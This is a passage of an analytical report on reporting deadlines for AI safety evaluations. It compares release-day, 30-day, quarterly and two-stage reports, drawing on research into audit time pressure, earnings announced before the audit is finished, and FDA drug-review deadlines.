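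South Korea has better records, because auditors there must disclose the dates of their fieldwork and the hours that each rank worked. Heo, Kwon and Tan used these records to study 1,016 audits for the 2014 financial year in *Auditors' Responses to Workload Imbalance and the Impact on Audit Quality*. They counted an audit as busy if at least 70% of its year-end fieldwork took place while the firm was working for more than a fifth of its clients at once. Busy audits were followed by larger discretionary accruals and more misstatements.

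Quality may have fallen because senior auditors, who do much of the demanding fieldwork, spent less time on busy audits. Partners and juniors spent about as much time as usual. Quality fell less when auditors had done more of the work before the end of the year, but firms didn't do more of this early work for their busy audits, even though the rush comes every year.

A quarterly deadline shared by all AI developers could create a similar rush for the few organisations that review their reports. Deadlines set relative to each model's release would spread the reviews out more, unless developers released models at about the same time.

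### When another client takes the auditor's time

Auditors can also have less time for one company because another needs more. Afzali, Afzali and Ittonen (2024), in *Distracted auditors, audit effort, and earnings quality*, studied healthy US companies whose audit office also had clients in financial trouble. A healthy company has little influence over whether its auditor's other clients get into trouble, so its own messy accounts are unlikely to cause the extra pressure. When troubled clients provided more of an office's fees, the healthy companies' audits took longer, and those companies inflated their profits by about 0.2% to 0.3% of their assets, or about $1 million for a company with $400 million in assets.

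Offices with many troubled clients may still attract a different kind of healthy client, so Afzali and colleagues reweighted the companies to match the two groups on characteristics such as size. The estimated delay fell from 3.3% to 0.7%, or from two days to less than half a day for a 60-day audit. Most of the apparent delay may therefore have come from differences between the companies. The finding about inflated profits remained after the reweighting.

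The SEC's shorter deadlines put the same kind of pressure on companies they didn't apply to. *Unexpected Consequences* compared small companies, which kept their 90-day deadline, by how many of their auditor's other clients had to file sooner. After the rules changed, audits took longer at small companies whose auditors had many such clients than at those whose auditors had few. The first group was also more likely to change auditors, and the companies that moved to a less burdened one got their audits finished sooner.

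This comparison largely avoids the selection problem, because the small companies' own deadline stayed the same and the pressure came from other clients. But it can't separate the effect of the shorter deadlines from that of the new internal-control audits, and audits that take longer aren't necessarily worse.

*The Office Effects of Audit Time Pressure* found that, within the same office, audits became faster for clients under pressure and slower for the others, which suggests that auditors moved time from one group to the other. Offices where more clients were under pressure also had more late filings and lower audit quality across all their clients. A company could therefore get a worse audit partly because its auditor's other clients had to file sooner.

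## What happens when results are announced before the audit is finished?

More time for an audit is less useful if the company has already announced its profit. An auditor who then finds a mistake has to ask for a public correction, and in one experiment senior auditors were less willing to do that than to change a draft. Announcing results before the audit was finished became common in the United States after 2004, when audits took longer but companies kept the same announcement dates. An AI company still testing a model that is already on sale could face a similar problem.

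### How companies came to announce first

Most public companies publish their annual profit in a press release, called an earnings announcement, before or when they file the full 10-K. Investors respond more strongly to the announcement than to the 10-K, although no rule requires anyone to audit the figures in it, according to Schroeder (2013), in *What Is the Role of Auditing in Earnings Announcement Disclosures?*

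Before 2004, companies made about three-quarters of their annual announcements on or after the day the auditor signed. Then two new standards took effect from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created to oversee the audits of public companies. One introduced the internal-control audits, and the other tightened the rules on auditors' records of their work. Bronson, Hogan and colleagues (2011), in *The unintended consequences of PCAOB auditing Standard Nos. 2 and 3*, found that the average time from the end of the financial year to the auditor's signature was 46 to 50 days in 2000–2003, then rose to 62 days in 2004 and 65 in 2005.

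Most companies kept their old announcement dates, because investors wanted the figures and might have taken a delay as a sign of trouble. Auditors also had a reason to avoid delays. Chapman, Drake and colleagues found in *Earnings Announcement Delays and Implications for the Auditor-Client Relationship* that companies were more likely to change auditors after a late announcement.

Suppose a company always announced its profit 50 days after the end of the year, and its auditor used to sign on day 48. If the audit then took 16 days longer, the company would announce two weeks before the auditor signed, without having changed anything itself. Bronson and colleagues found that the share of companies announcing after the audit fell from nearly 70% in 2000–2001 to around 20% in 2005. Later estimates vary with the sample, but all show that most companies now announce before the audit is finished,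 by about 16 days on average.

The SEC shortened the 10-K deadline partly because it assumed in 2002 that audits were "essentially complete" when companies announced their profits, as Schroeder notes. That was a fair assumption about most companies then, but within three years it was wrong.

Auditors can still have a lot of work left when a company announces its earnings. Bhaskar, Hopkins and Schroeder surveyed 108 auditors, mostly partners and senior managers, for *An Investigation of Auditors' Judgments When Companies Release Earnings Before Audit Completion* (2019). The auditors reported that an average of 18% of the audit hours remained when a client announced early, or about 900 hours of a 5,000-hour audit, though their answers varied widely. About 27% of them rated the chance that important estimates were still unsettled at 6 or higher on an 11-point scale.

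### An experiment with senior auditors

The same researchers ran an experiment to test whether an early announcement affects auditors' judgement. They used answers from 114 auditors with a median of 17 years' experience, about two-thirds of them partners or directors. About a third of those who opened the materials quit before finishing, at similar rates in every group.

Each auditor read about an invented company with a doubtful tax estimate. The company expected future tax savings, which it could use only if it earned enough profit. If it probably wouldn't, it had to write down the savings, which would reduce this year's profit. The company had written down nothing and assumed that its pre-tax income would rise from $50.3 million to $64.9 million the next year, then grow by 8% a year.

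The audit firm's tax specialists doubted these assumptions. If income started from the current $50.3 million, the company would need a write-down of about $4.8 million at 6% annual growth, or about $13.7 million at 3%. Both amounts were above the $2.5 million threshold the auditors were to use for materiality. Under the company's own income forecast, however, no write-down was necessary at either growth rate, so the auditors had to use their judgement.

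Bhaskar and colleagues randomly assigned some auditors to read that the company had announced its unaudited profit about 16 days earlier, and others to see the same figures in a draft that the company would publish with its 10-K in about two weeks. They also randomly varied the strength of the audit committee, the group of directors who oversee the accounts and the auditor. An ordinary committee satisfied the legal requirements but met infrequently and asked few questions. A strong one had more accounting expertise, met often, asked probing questions and helped to settle disputes.

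The auditors then rated, from 1 to 11, how likely they were to recommend a correction and how likely the company's figure was to be reasonable.

| Audit committee | Profit announced? | Likelihood of recommending a correction | Likelihood that the figure is reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 7.69 | 4.97 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 6.46 | 5.89 |
| Strong | No | 8.12 | 4.67 |
| Strong | Yes | 7.79 | 4.13 |

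With an ordinary committee, the announcement lowered the likelihood of a correction by 1.23 points, about half the typical spread among auditors. Auditors in this group were roughly undecided after the announcement, while the other three groups leaned towards a correction. This is a moderate effect from a small sample. It is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which the researchers used because they had predicted the direction.

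With a strong committee, the announcement made a difference of only 0.33 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers concluded that a strong committee removes the effect completely, but their evidence doesn't support so firm a conclusion. A standard test of whether the committee changed the announcement's effect on corrections was far from significant (*p* = 0.35). The test they had planned was significant, but it compared one group, which had an ordinary committee and an announced profit, to the other three groups combined. That group could have differed partly because strong committees make auditors stricter whether or not the profit is public.

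Strong audit committees are also uncommon. In a survey the researchers cite, finance chiefs said audit committees often heard about a disagreement only after managers and auditors had settled it.

Auditors' attachment to their profession may also matter. Those who identified strongly with it, for example by taking criticism of auditors personally, were less committed to defending the client's figure. With an ordinary committee, the announcement lowered their likelihood of a correction by 0.69 points, compared with 1.25 for the others. But these groups had only 12 to 17 people each, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign how strongly auditors identified with the profession.

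A 2003 experiment by Kadous, Kennedy and Peecher found almost the opposite. When a client had already published a doubtful figure in two quarterly reports, auditors felt more pressure to accept the client's accounting but were less likely to do so. Other researchers later suggested that the pressure was so obvious that auditors could no longer believe they were being objective. Bhaskar and colleagues think early announcements have since become too ordinary to have this effect. In their own experiment, auditors with more clients that announced early were less likely to require a correction, whichever version of the case they read. That fits their explanation, although such auditors may differ in other ways.

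### A change of mind or a higher price

An announcement could make an auditor more lenient, either because the auditor comes to believe the published number or because the auditor doubts it but wants to avoid a public correction.

Announcing results early can change what an auditor does without changing what they believe about the accounts, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that letting a material error through would do the auditor 10 units of expected harm through lawsuits and lost reputation, and that insisting on a correction to a draft would do 2 units through arguments with the client. An auditor who cares only about these harms will insist if the chance of an error is above 20%. If correcting an announced figure does 5 units of harm, the threshold rises to 50%. An auditor who thinks there is a 40% chance of an error would then insist on correcting a draft but leave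 an announced figure alone.

An auditor who is committed to the published figure and wants it to be right may look less hard for problems and lower their estimate of the chance of an error from 40% to 15%. That auditor wouldn't insist on a correction even if making one were as easy as changing a draft.

The experiment gives some evidence of this second effect. With an ordinary committee, auditors rated the company's figure as more reasonable when it was already public, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They also reported being more committed to building a case that the figure was reasonable. Auditors who were more committed opened fewer of six optional pieces of evidence, including fewer that supported the company and fewer that contradicted it, which suggests that they were less curious and not just selective.

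Most participants (69%) also thought that other auditors at their level would have reached the same judgement whether or not the profit was public. The researchers took this to mean that the effect was unintentional. It could also mean that auditors don't like to admit that a press release influences their colleagues.

The two explanations are still hard to separate. The company was invented, so no participant could lose a client, but senior auditors know from experience how damaging a public correction can be, and they may have answered as they would at work. They may also have rated the figure as reasonable to justify a decision they had already made. A better test would be to tell some participants that a correction would have no consequences for the company or the auditor. If the announcement still made them more lenient, the penalty couldn't be the whole explanation.

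The right remedy depends on whether an auditor is reluctant to correct an announced result publicly or no longer sees anything wrong with it. Reducing the penalty for public corrections, for example by having every company issue a routine update on a fixed date, would help with reluctance. It would do little for an auditor who sees nothing to correct. In that case, someone with no stake in the announced result needs to give a second opinion.

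### Corrections to announced profits

Companies sometimes announce one profit and then report a different one in their 10-K, the audited annual filing. Bronson and colleagues counted 12 such cases in 2000 and 186 in 2005. They estimated that the 2005 figure would have been 35% lower if companies had still waited for the audit to finish before announcing results as often as they used to.

That would be about 65 fewer revisions, a little over a third of the increase since 2000. Something else must explain the rest, and the new internal-control audits are an obvious candidate, as they are for restatements.

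An increase in revisions is partly good, because each one means investors learned of an error within weeks. The experiment suggests it is more worrying when an auditor finds a doubtful figure and lets it stand. A count of revisions leaves out these cases, so it may understate the harm.

Companies have good reasons to avoid revising a profit in public. Bronson and colleagues found that share prices fell when companies announced a coming revision in a press release or an 8-K, as 35% of the revising companies did. Another 46% first published the corrected number in the 10-K, and their share prices didn't react significantly. Those revisions were generally smaller, so it isn't clear that the quieter method prevented a fall in price. The remaining 19% had warned in the original announcement that the number might change. Investors reacted less strongly to good news from these companies and more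 strongly to bad news.

Schroeder reports that Groupon, an online discount company, announced its results on February 8, 2012. On March 30 it lowered them by four cents a share because its auditor had raised concerns about how it recorded revenue, and investors sued.

Such revisions can also hurt auditors. Bhaskar and colleagues cite a 2017 study which found that companies were more likely to dismiss their auditors after a revision, and that later audit fees were lower. An auditor who needs another week therefore risks losing the client either by delaying the announcement or by correcting it afterwards.

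The auditor's easiest option is to let the company leave a proposed correction unmade. In *The Costs of Waiving Audit Adjustments*, Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper studied a large sample of audits that the PCAOB had inspected. Unmade corrections were associated with more material misstatements and with incentives to meet profit targets. The study didn't examine early announcements, but a company that has just told investors it met its target has an especially strong reason to resist a correction.

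### Do weaker companies announce before the audit ends?

Marshall, Schroeder and Yohn (2019), in *An Incomplete Audit at the Earnings Announcement*, compared companies that announced earnings before their audits were complete with companies that announced afterward. Those that announced afterward were less likely to need a restatement later, were less likely to meet or beat expectations, and had fewer discretionary accruals that raised their profits. These results suggest that accounts are better when the audit comes first.

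Investors seemed to notice the difference, giving more weight to good news and less to bad news if the audit was already complete. This held when the researchers included the market's response to the 10-K, so investors weren't just worried that the company might revise its profit in the next few weeks. They seem to have suspected that the profit was still too high after the audit.

These studies can't rule out that companies with weaker accounts are more likely to announce before the audit is complete, much as messy accounts can explain errors in audits signed near the filing deadline. This could be true even if the weaker companies announce no sooner than others. If two companies both announce on day 50, and one audit ends on day 45 while the other runs to day 65 because the accounts are messy, only the second company counts as having announced early.

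This is less of a problem for Bronson and colleagues, because the 2004 rules, which companies did not choose, pushed many of them into announcing results before the audit was finished. The researchers also adjusted for other characteristics of the companies that revised their profits. But the new audits probably took longest at companies with weak controls, which would also have had more errors to find.

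Another gap in the public records is that they show when the auditor signed but not how much work was left on the day of the announcement. An audit that needed only a signature therefore looks the same as one with a fifth of its hours left.

Auditors in the experiment were randomly assigned and all judged the same accounts, so weaker companies can't explain the result. The experiment can't show how often auditors let errors through in real audits. The studies of company records found worse accounts where the experiment would lead us to expect them, so announcing results before the audit is finished probably does some harm. The amount of harm is uncertain because nobody has found a way to randomly assign announcement dates to real companies.

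Early announcements also tend to contain less detail. In 23,134 announcements from 2001 to 2011, Schroeder found that companies published more lines of their accounts when the audit was complete or nearly complete, especially from the balance sheet and the cash flow statement. Managers may have left out figures they weren't yet sure of. Leaving them out makes a later correction less likely, but it gives investors less to check the profit against.

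### Less time to complete the audit file

Auditors also have time after they publish their report to put their records in order. The PCAOB recently cut this period from 45 days to 14.

The change doesn't shorten the audit. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1215*, the auditor must finish all the necessary work, and the senior members of the team must review the records, before the report comes out. The days after that are only for assembling the file.

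When the PCAOB adopted the change in May 2024, it said a shorter period would "reduce the window of opportunity for improper alteration" of the records (PCAOB, 2024). For example, an auditor who had never finished checking an estimate could use the extra weeks to write a note suggesting that they had. The PCAOB also wanted to start its inspections sooner, and the Federal Register (2024) notice adds that electronic files take less time to assemble than paper ones.

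The Center for Audit Quality (2023), which represents the audit profession, supported this cut as long as firms had enough time to prepare. The profession had resisted the SEC's shorter filing deadlines in 2002. The reaction may have differed because this rule shortens the time for paperwork, not testing. Some of that paperwork could still move into the busiest weeks of the audit, when staff have the least time for it.

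The PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit (AS 1000)* applied the new limit first to firms that audited more than 100 public companies in 2024, for financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. Smaller firms got another year. For companies with a December year-end, the large firms' first files under the limit therefore date from early 2026, too recent to show whether audits have improved.

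After the 14 days, auditors can still add to the file, but they can't delete anything. Each addition must include the date, the name of the person who prepared it and the reason for it, so an inspector can tell what was in the file when it closed and what was added later.

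## How far does evidence about company accounts apply to AI evaluations?

Accounting research gives good reason to expect that AI evaluations get worse when a deadline leaves evaluators less time, but it is a poor guide to how much worse. AI companies differ from companies filing accounts in several ways, some of which raise the estimate and some of which lower it. Studies of drug approvals are a closer comparison, because a regulator checks a drug before anyone can buy it, but researchers dispute their results.

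### How many errors come to light?

Accountants broadly agree on what correct accounts look like. An outside auditor checks them, investors can sue over false ones, and restatements reveal some of the errors. AI companies face few of these checks. They mostly choose their own tests and thresholds, and California law excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. Anthropic notes in its policy that there are "no well-established organizations or procedures" for outside review of its risk reports.

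A dangerous ability that an evaluation missed may also stay hidden for a long time. People will discover it only if someone later tests the model more thoroughly, or misuses it and gets caught.

This makes the effect of rushing very hard to see in AI reports. Suppose rushing raises the share of seriously flawed reports from 10% to 16%. If 2,000 companies publish accounts and 30% of the flawed ones are eventually restated, researchers will see 96 restatements instead of 60. If AI companies publish 40 capability reports and only 5% of the flawed ones are ever discovered, the expected number of discoveries rises from 0.2 to 0.32. Most likely nobody would discover a flawed report in either case, so a clean record for release-day reports is almost no evidence that they are sound.

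Weak checks probably also make rushing more harmful. Hurried auditors cut back on work that a reviewer can't easily check. Much of an AI evaluation is work like this, such as trying harder to bring out a model's abilities or reading its failed attempts.

But weak checks also make extra time less useful. An audit firm with two more weeks knows that an inspector may read its file, whereas an AI company can use the time to work on its next model, and outsiders may not notice. Google's first report on Gemini 2.5 Pro was late and still lacked detail. A short deadline may therefore harm AI evaluations more than the accounting studies suggest, and a longer one may help them less.

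### Thirty days compared with none

The SEC shortened the deadline for annual reports from 90 days to 75, and later to 60 for the largest companies. For AI evaluations, the choice is between a report due on the day of release and one due 30 or more days later. That difference looks far bigger, comparable to making companies file their annual reports on the last day of the fiscal year, which no researcher has had a chance to study.

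The comparison is a little unfair because testers can start work on a model before its release, while accountants can't close a year's books until the year ends. A fairer comparison counts all the days available for testing and writing. If a company has a testable model 21 days before launch, a release-day deadline gives it 21 days, and a deadline 30 days later gives it 51. The earlier deadline cuts the available time by 59%, compared with 17% for the SEC's first cut and 33% for both cuts together. If the company has the model 90 days before launch, the earlier deadline cuts the time by 25%, from 120 days to 90, which is within the range that accounting researchers studied.

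The accounting evidence therefore applies best to companies that start testing early. If larger cuts in preparation time do more harm, the effect on the full report could be larger than any found in the accounting studies for the one- to three-week schedules common at OpenAI and Anthropic.

All of these studies also looked at deadlines that got shorter. Lengthening a deadline may not undo the damage, because a company that has learned to write a report in a week may give its staff other work for the rest of the month.

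### A finished year and an open decision

Company accounts describe a year that is over, so publishing the annual report two weeks later makes investors wait longer for the details but doesn't change the company's profit for that year. An AI evaluation, by contrast, can change what the company does next.

OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after it determined that the model's hacking abilities could reach the company's "critical" threshold, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). At launch, it limited the most powerful of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers. If OpenAI had made this finding 30 days after launch, customers would already have had the model.

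Research on company accounts can't measure this benefit, so it understates the value of testing early. Publishing early may not be as valuable as testing early, because OpenAI acted on its own staff's findings weeks before it published the system card.

The experiment on announced profits raises a different concern, that people become less willing to find fault with a result once it is public. Withdrawing a model from millions of users is a much bigger step than revising a profit figure, so evaluators whose report is due after launch could be under more pressure than the auditors in the experiment were. But those auditors worked for an independent firm, while the staff who evaluate an AI model usually work for the company that wants to sell it and know the planned launch date. They are already under pressure before the launch, so the launch itself may add less. Nobody has measured this at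 an AI company.

### Do companies get used to a short deadline?

The SEC's first cut to filing deadlines did more harm than the second, and the harm at middle-sized companies faded, which suggests that companies adapt. This evidence is weak because new audits began in the same years and only the largest companies faced the second cut.

If companies do adapt, most of the harm from a release-day deadline should come in the first year or two. OpenAI and Anthropic usually published reports at launch before California required it, so they have already had that time to adapt. The faults critics found in their reports in 2025 and 2026 are therefore more likely to last. A developer that has never published such a report may have a harder first year.

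Adapting is also easier when the work is repetitive. A finance department prepares much the same report every year. At an AI company, writing will probably speed up more than testing. The company can reuse a report's format, as Anthropic did to produce its long safety arguments much sooner, but it can't keep using a test that is too easy for its latest model, and it has to elicit each new model's abilities from scratch.

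It is harder to say whether AI companies are more like the largest public companies, which coped with the shorter deadlines, or the middle-sized ones, which made more mistakes. AI companies have plenty of money, but the largest public companies probably coped because they had big finance departments. An AI company's evaluations depend on a few specialists, and it can't quickly add more. A very rich AI company with a small testing team may therefore respond to shorter deadlines more like a middle-sized company.

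### Drugs approved just before the deadline

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell a new drug. In the two decades before 1992, it had no time limit for these reviews. A law that year let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more reviewers. In return, the law set deadlines of six months for drugs that offered an important advance and 12 months for others, and the second limit fell to 10 months in 1997. The FDA had to meet the deadline for nine out of ten drugs or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

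The deadlines clearly affected when the FDA made its decisions. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) examined 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a drug still waiting for approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Before the deadlines, approvals didn't bunch up in the sixth month.

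Whether this made drugs less safe is disputed. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, *New England Journal of Medicine*, March 2008) found more safety problems among drugs approved shortly before their deadlines. FDA officials challenged the data, and the researchers revised their figures. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline later had severe problems (originally 14%), compared with 5% of the 226 other drugs (originally 3%). A severe problem meant that the drug left the market or got a "black box" warning, the most serious on a US drug label. Carpenter admitted missing four or five of these warnings and said that the FDA had missed many too.

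A few mistakes in data like these can change the conclusion. The revised percentages correspond to about 13 troubled drugs near the deadline and 11 among the rest. The gap of ten percentage points is about two and a half times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But if four of the 13 had not been approved near the deadline, the rates would be 11% and 7%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

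The 2012 follow-up used 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and adjusted for the disease, the drug's novelty and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of getting a new black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of being withdrawn for safety reasons. The published standard errors imply 95% ranges of roughly 1.2 to 8.7 for the first figure and 1.5 to 32 for the second, so the real effect could be modest or very large.

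*Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, replied that the follow-up also contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After correcting the data and including those explanations, they found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Lanthier and Nardinelli had also written the FDA's reply to the 2008 study, so both sides had an earlier position to defend.

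A separate study in *JAMA* supports Carpenter's side. It covered 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Safety problems were 1.9 times as frequent among products approved near a deadline (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05), according to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Many Drugs Face Safety Issues After FDA Approval*. Products that the FDA reviewed in less than 200 days had fewer than half as many problems as the others.

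That last result shows why the studies are hard to interpret, since the quickest reviews were probably of the simplest drugs. If difficult drugs take longer to review and also cause more trouble later, drugs approved near the deadline will look worse than the quick ones even if nobody rushed. Messy company accounts create the same problem for studies of late audits. Carpenter and colleagues partly addressed the problem for drugs by comparing those approved just before the deadline with those that had reached the same stage of review in the years before deadlines. The drugs approved just before the deadline still looked worse, but doctors and regulators have become better at detecting side effects, so the older drugs may have had problems that went unrecorded.

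Some evidence suggests what reviewers gave up. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of too little time at the end of a review, when the agency consults outside experts and settles the warnings on the label. Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an outside advisory committee, but for drugs approved in the last two months, the link was statistically significant in only one of two analyses. Interpretation and outside advice also tend to come late in an AI evaluation, so they may be the first to suffer there too.

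People also rush to meet informal deadlines. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 18.64% of drug approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea came in December, more than double the average for the other months. Approvals also rose at the end of each month and before national holidays. In the United States and Europe, where the researchers had data on safety, drugs approved at these times had more side effects. The December drugs didn't seem more complicated than others, and the surge was larger in years when a regulator had approved few drugs before December. The researchers thought officials were trying to finish pending work before these dates.

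An AI company's own launch date could also cause it to rush evaluations, and that date would still apply if the government moved the reporting deadline. This weakens the case that the reporting deadline causes the rush.

If the FDA gets another month to review a drug, the drug stays off the market for that month, whereas customers can use an AI model while the company takes another month to write its report. The drug studies therefore support more testing time before launch, but they don't directly support a report that comes after it. Cohen, Gurun and Li suggested adding time before launch by having regulators hold back some of the drugs approved in busy periods and review them again before giving final approval.

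Unlike the FDA, an AI company judges its own products and loses money if it decides to wait. It is therefore probably more tempted than the FDA to do worse work in order to finish on time.

### When the next model arrives in eleven weeks

A report due after 30 days loses more of its value when companies release models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, at first to a limited set of organisations. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days later, on November 17 (Rojas 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra the company's "new frontier model". A 30-day report on GPT-6 Astra would have been due on October 3, 40% of the way through that model's time as the newest Astra model.

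The share of time when the latest full report describes the previous model is the reporting delay divided by the time between releases. With a 30-day delay, it would be 20% if releases were five months apart and 67% if they were 45 days apart. If a company released a new top model every month, the full report would always describe the previous one.

A report on a model can still be useful after the model's successor comes out, because customers may go on using the older model and a thief who has copied it can keep it indefinitely. The report can also help people judge the next model. In this case, outsiders would have had 45 days to read the report on GPT-6 Astra and object to its methods before OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra. They would probably not have had a thorough outside review by then, because METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports took a median of 69 days. A review that took that long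 would have come out on December 11, more than three weeks after the newer model.

Quarterly reports can take even longer to reach the public. Suppose a company describes its models as of the last day of each quarter and publishes 30 days later, the longest gap Anthropic's policy allows. The report covering GPT-6 Astra would have come out on October 30, 57 days after the model's release. The report covering GPT-6.2 Astra would come out on January 30, 74 days after its release. If release dates fall at random within the quarter and each model is the newest for 75 days, about half of models will have a successor before the first quarterly report that covers them appears.

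Quick releases also make reporting on one model overlap with testing the next. Suppose a company launches a model every 75 days and spends the three weeks before each launch on testing. It then has 54 days between a launch and the next round of tests, more than enough for a report due after 30 days. If it launches every 45 days, it has only 24, and the last six days of writing fall in the testing period for the next model. Under the later deadline, writing the report would then take time from the next model's evaluation, much as audit offices seem to move staff from one client to another.

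That could already be a problem for OpenAI, which released GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra between the two Astra models (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*). Covering similar models in one report would help. Anthropic expects to do this in its risk reports, and the AI Office lets companies that sign its Code of Practice write a single Model Report for several models when they can't explain the risks of one without the others.

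A fast schedule also causes trouble for release-day reports, because the model may still be changing. Early users of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped before finishing tasks. Keverenge reported that OpenAI thought some of them had missed last-minute improvements. These users were reviewing the product rather than testing its safety, but safety tests can also cover an outdated version, as they did for o1. A month after release, a company can test the version its customers are using.

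### Four designs compared

The table compares four ways to set the deadline, assuming that no other rule requires testing before release. "Data" means at least one study or documented case, sometimes from accounting, supports the entry. "Reasoning" means none does, or the entry follows from the rule's design.

| | Release-day report | Report within 30 days | Quarterly risk report | Two-stage report |
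|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Reasoning: the company must have some results, but writing takes time from testing | Reasoning: more time to test, but the company can put it off | Reasoning: little effect on any one launch | Reasoning: the company must have some results, and a short report takes little time |
| Quality of the full report | Data: accounts got worse where audits became shorter, and hurried 8-Ks had fewer numbers | Data: mixed, since later AI reports were mostly better argued but Google's was thin | Data: Anthropic's explained more than its system cards, but METR found gaps | Data: a small gain, judging by amended 8-Ks on cyberattacks |
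| Pressure to confirm the launch decision | Reasoning: some, because bad news could delay the launch | Data: probably more, judging by the experiment on announced profits | Reasoning: similar, though routine reports may make corrections easier | Data: probably more, since the company has also published a first conclusion |
| Early warning to outsiders | Reasoning: on launch day, or sooner if the company chooses | Data: up to a month late, or 40% of GPT-6 Astra's time as the newest Astra model | Reasoning: up to about four months late | Data: prompt but short on detail, as with 8-Ks on cyberattacks |
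| Coverage of internal models | Reasoning: none before release | Reasoning: none before release | Data: possible, as Anthropic's August report covered an unreleased model | Reasoning: none before release |

The entries in the first row aren't based on data, because no government has changed a reporting deadline for AI models and measured the effect on testing. The accounting studies can't substitute for that evidence, because a company can't postpone the end of its financial year. A separate duty to test before release would change the entries in this row more than any choice among the four designs.

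The entries on the quality of the full report have the most evidence, but it is uneven. The entry on short deadlines draws on thousands of company reports, while the entries on later AI reports draw on only a handful of cases, mostly at Anthropic.

The quarterly report, which Greenblatt preferred, is the only one of the four that covers models the company hasn't released. It is also the slowest to warn the public about a new model. A government could combine it with a short report at launch. This would resemble California's rules, except that California keeps its summaries on internal models confidential.

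The two-stage report looks good in most rows, but it may be the most exposed to the problem with announced profits. After the first report, the company is selling the model and has publicly said the risk is acceptable. If it reached a different conclusion in the full report, it would have to contradict both that decision and that statement. Lawmakers could reduce this pressure by limiting the first report to facts, as the SEC does for acquisitions. These could include which tests the company ran, the scores, and which tests it hasn't finished. But outsiders wouldn't learn from a report without a conclusion why the company thought the model was safe enough to release, and Europe's interim reports have to include those reasons.

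A two-stage report also depends on the quality of the tests behind the first stage. Under a comparable FDA arrangement called accelerated approval, a company can sell a drug for a serious illness based on early signs that it works, but must confirm the benefit later. In the *JAMA* study, products approved this way had 2.2 times as many safety problems as others. This doesn't show that the arrangement was a mistake, because the products may have been riskier to begin with and some patients had no good alternative. The equivalent risk for an AI model is that the company takes the short first report as permission to shorten its tests.
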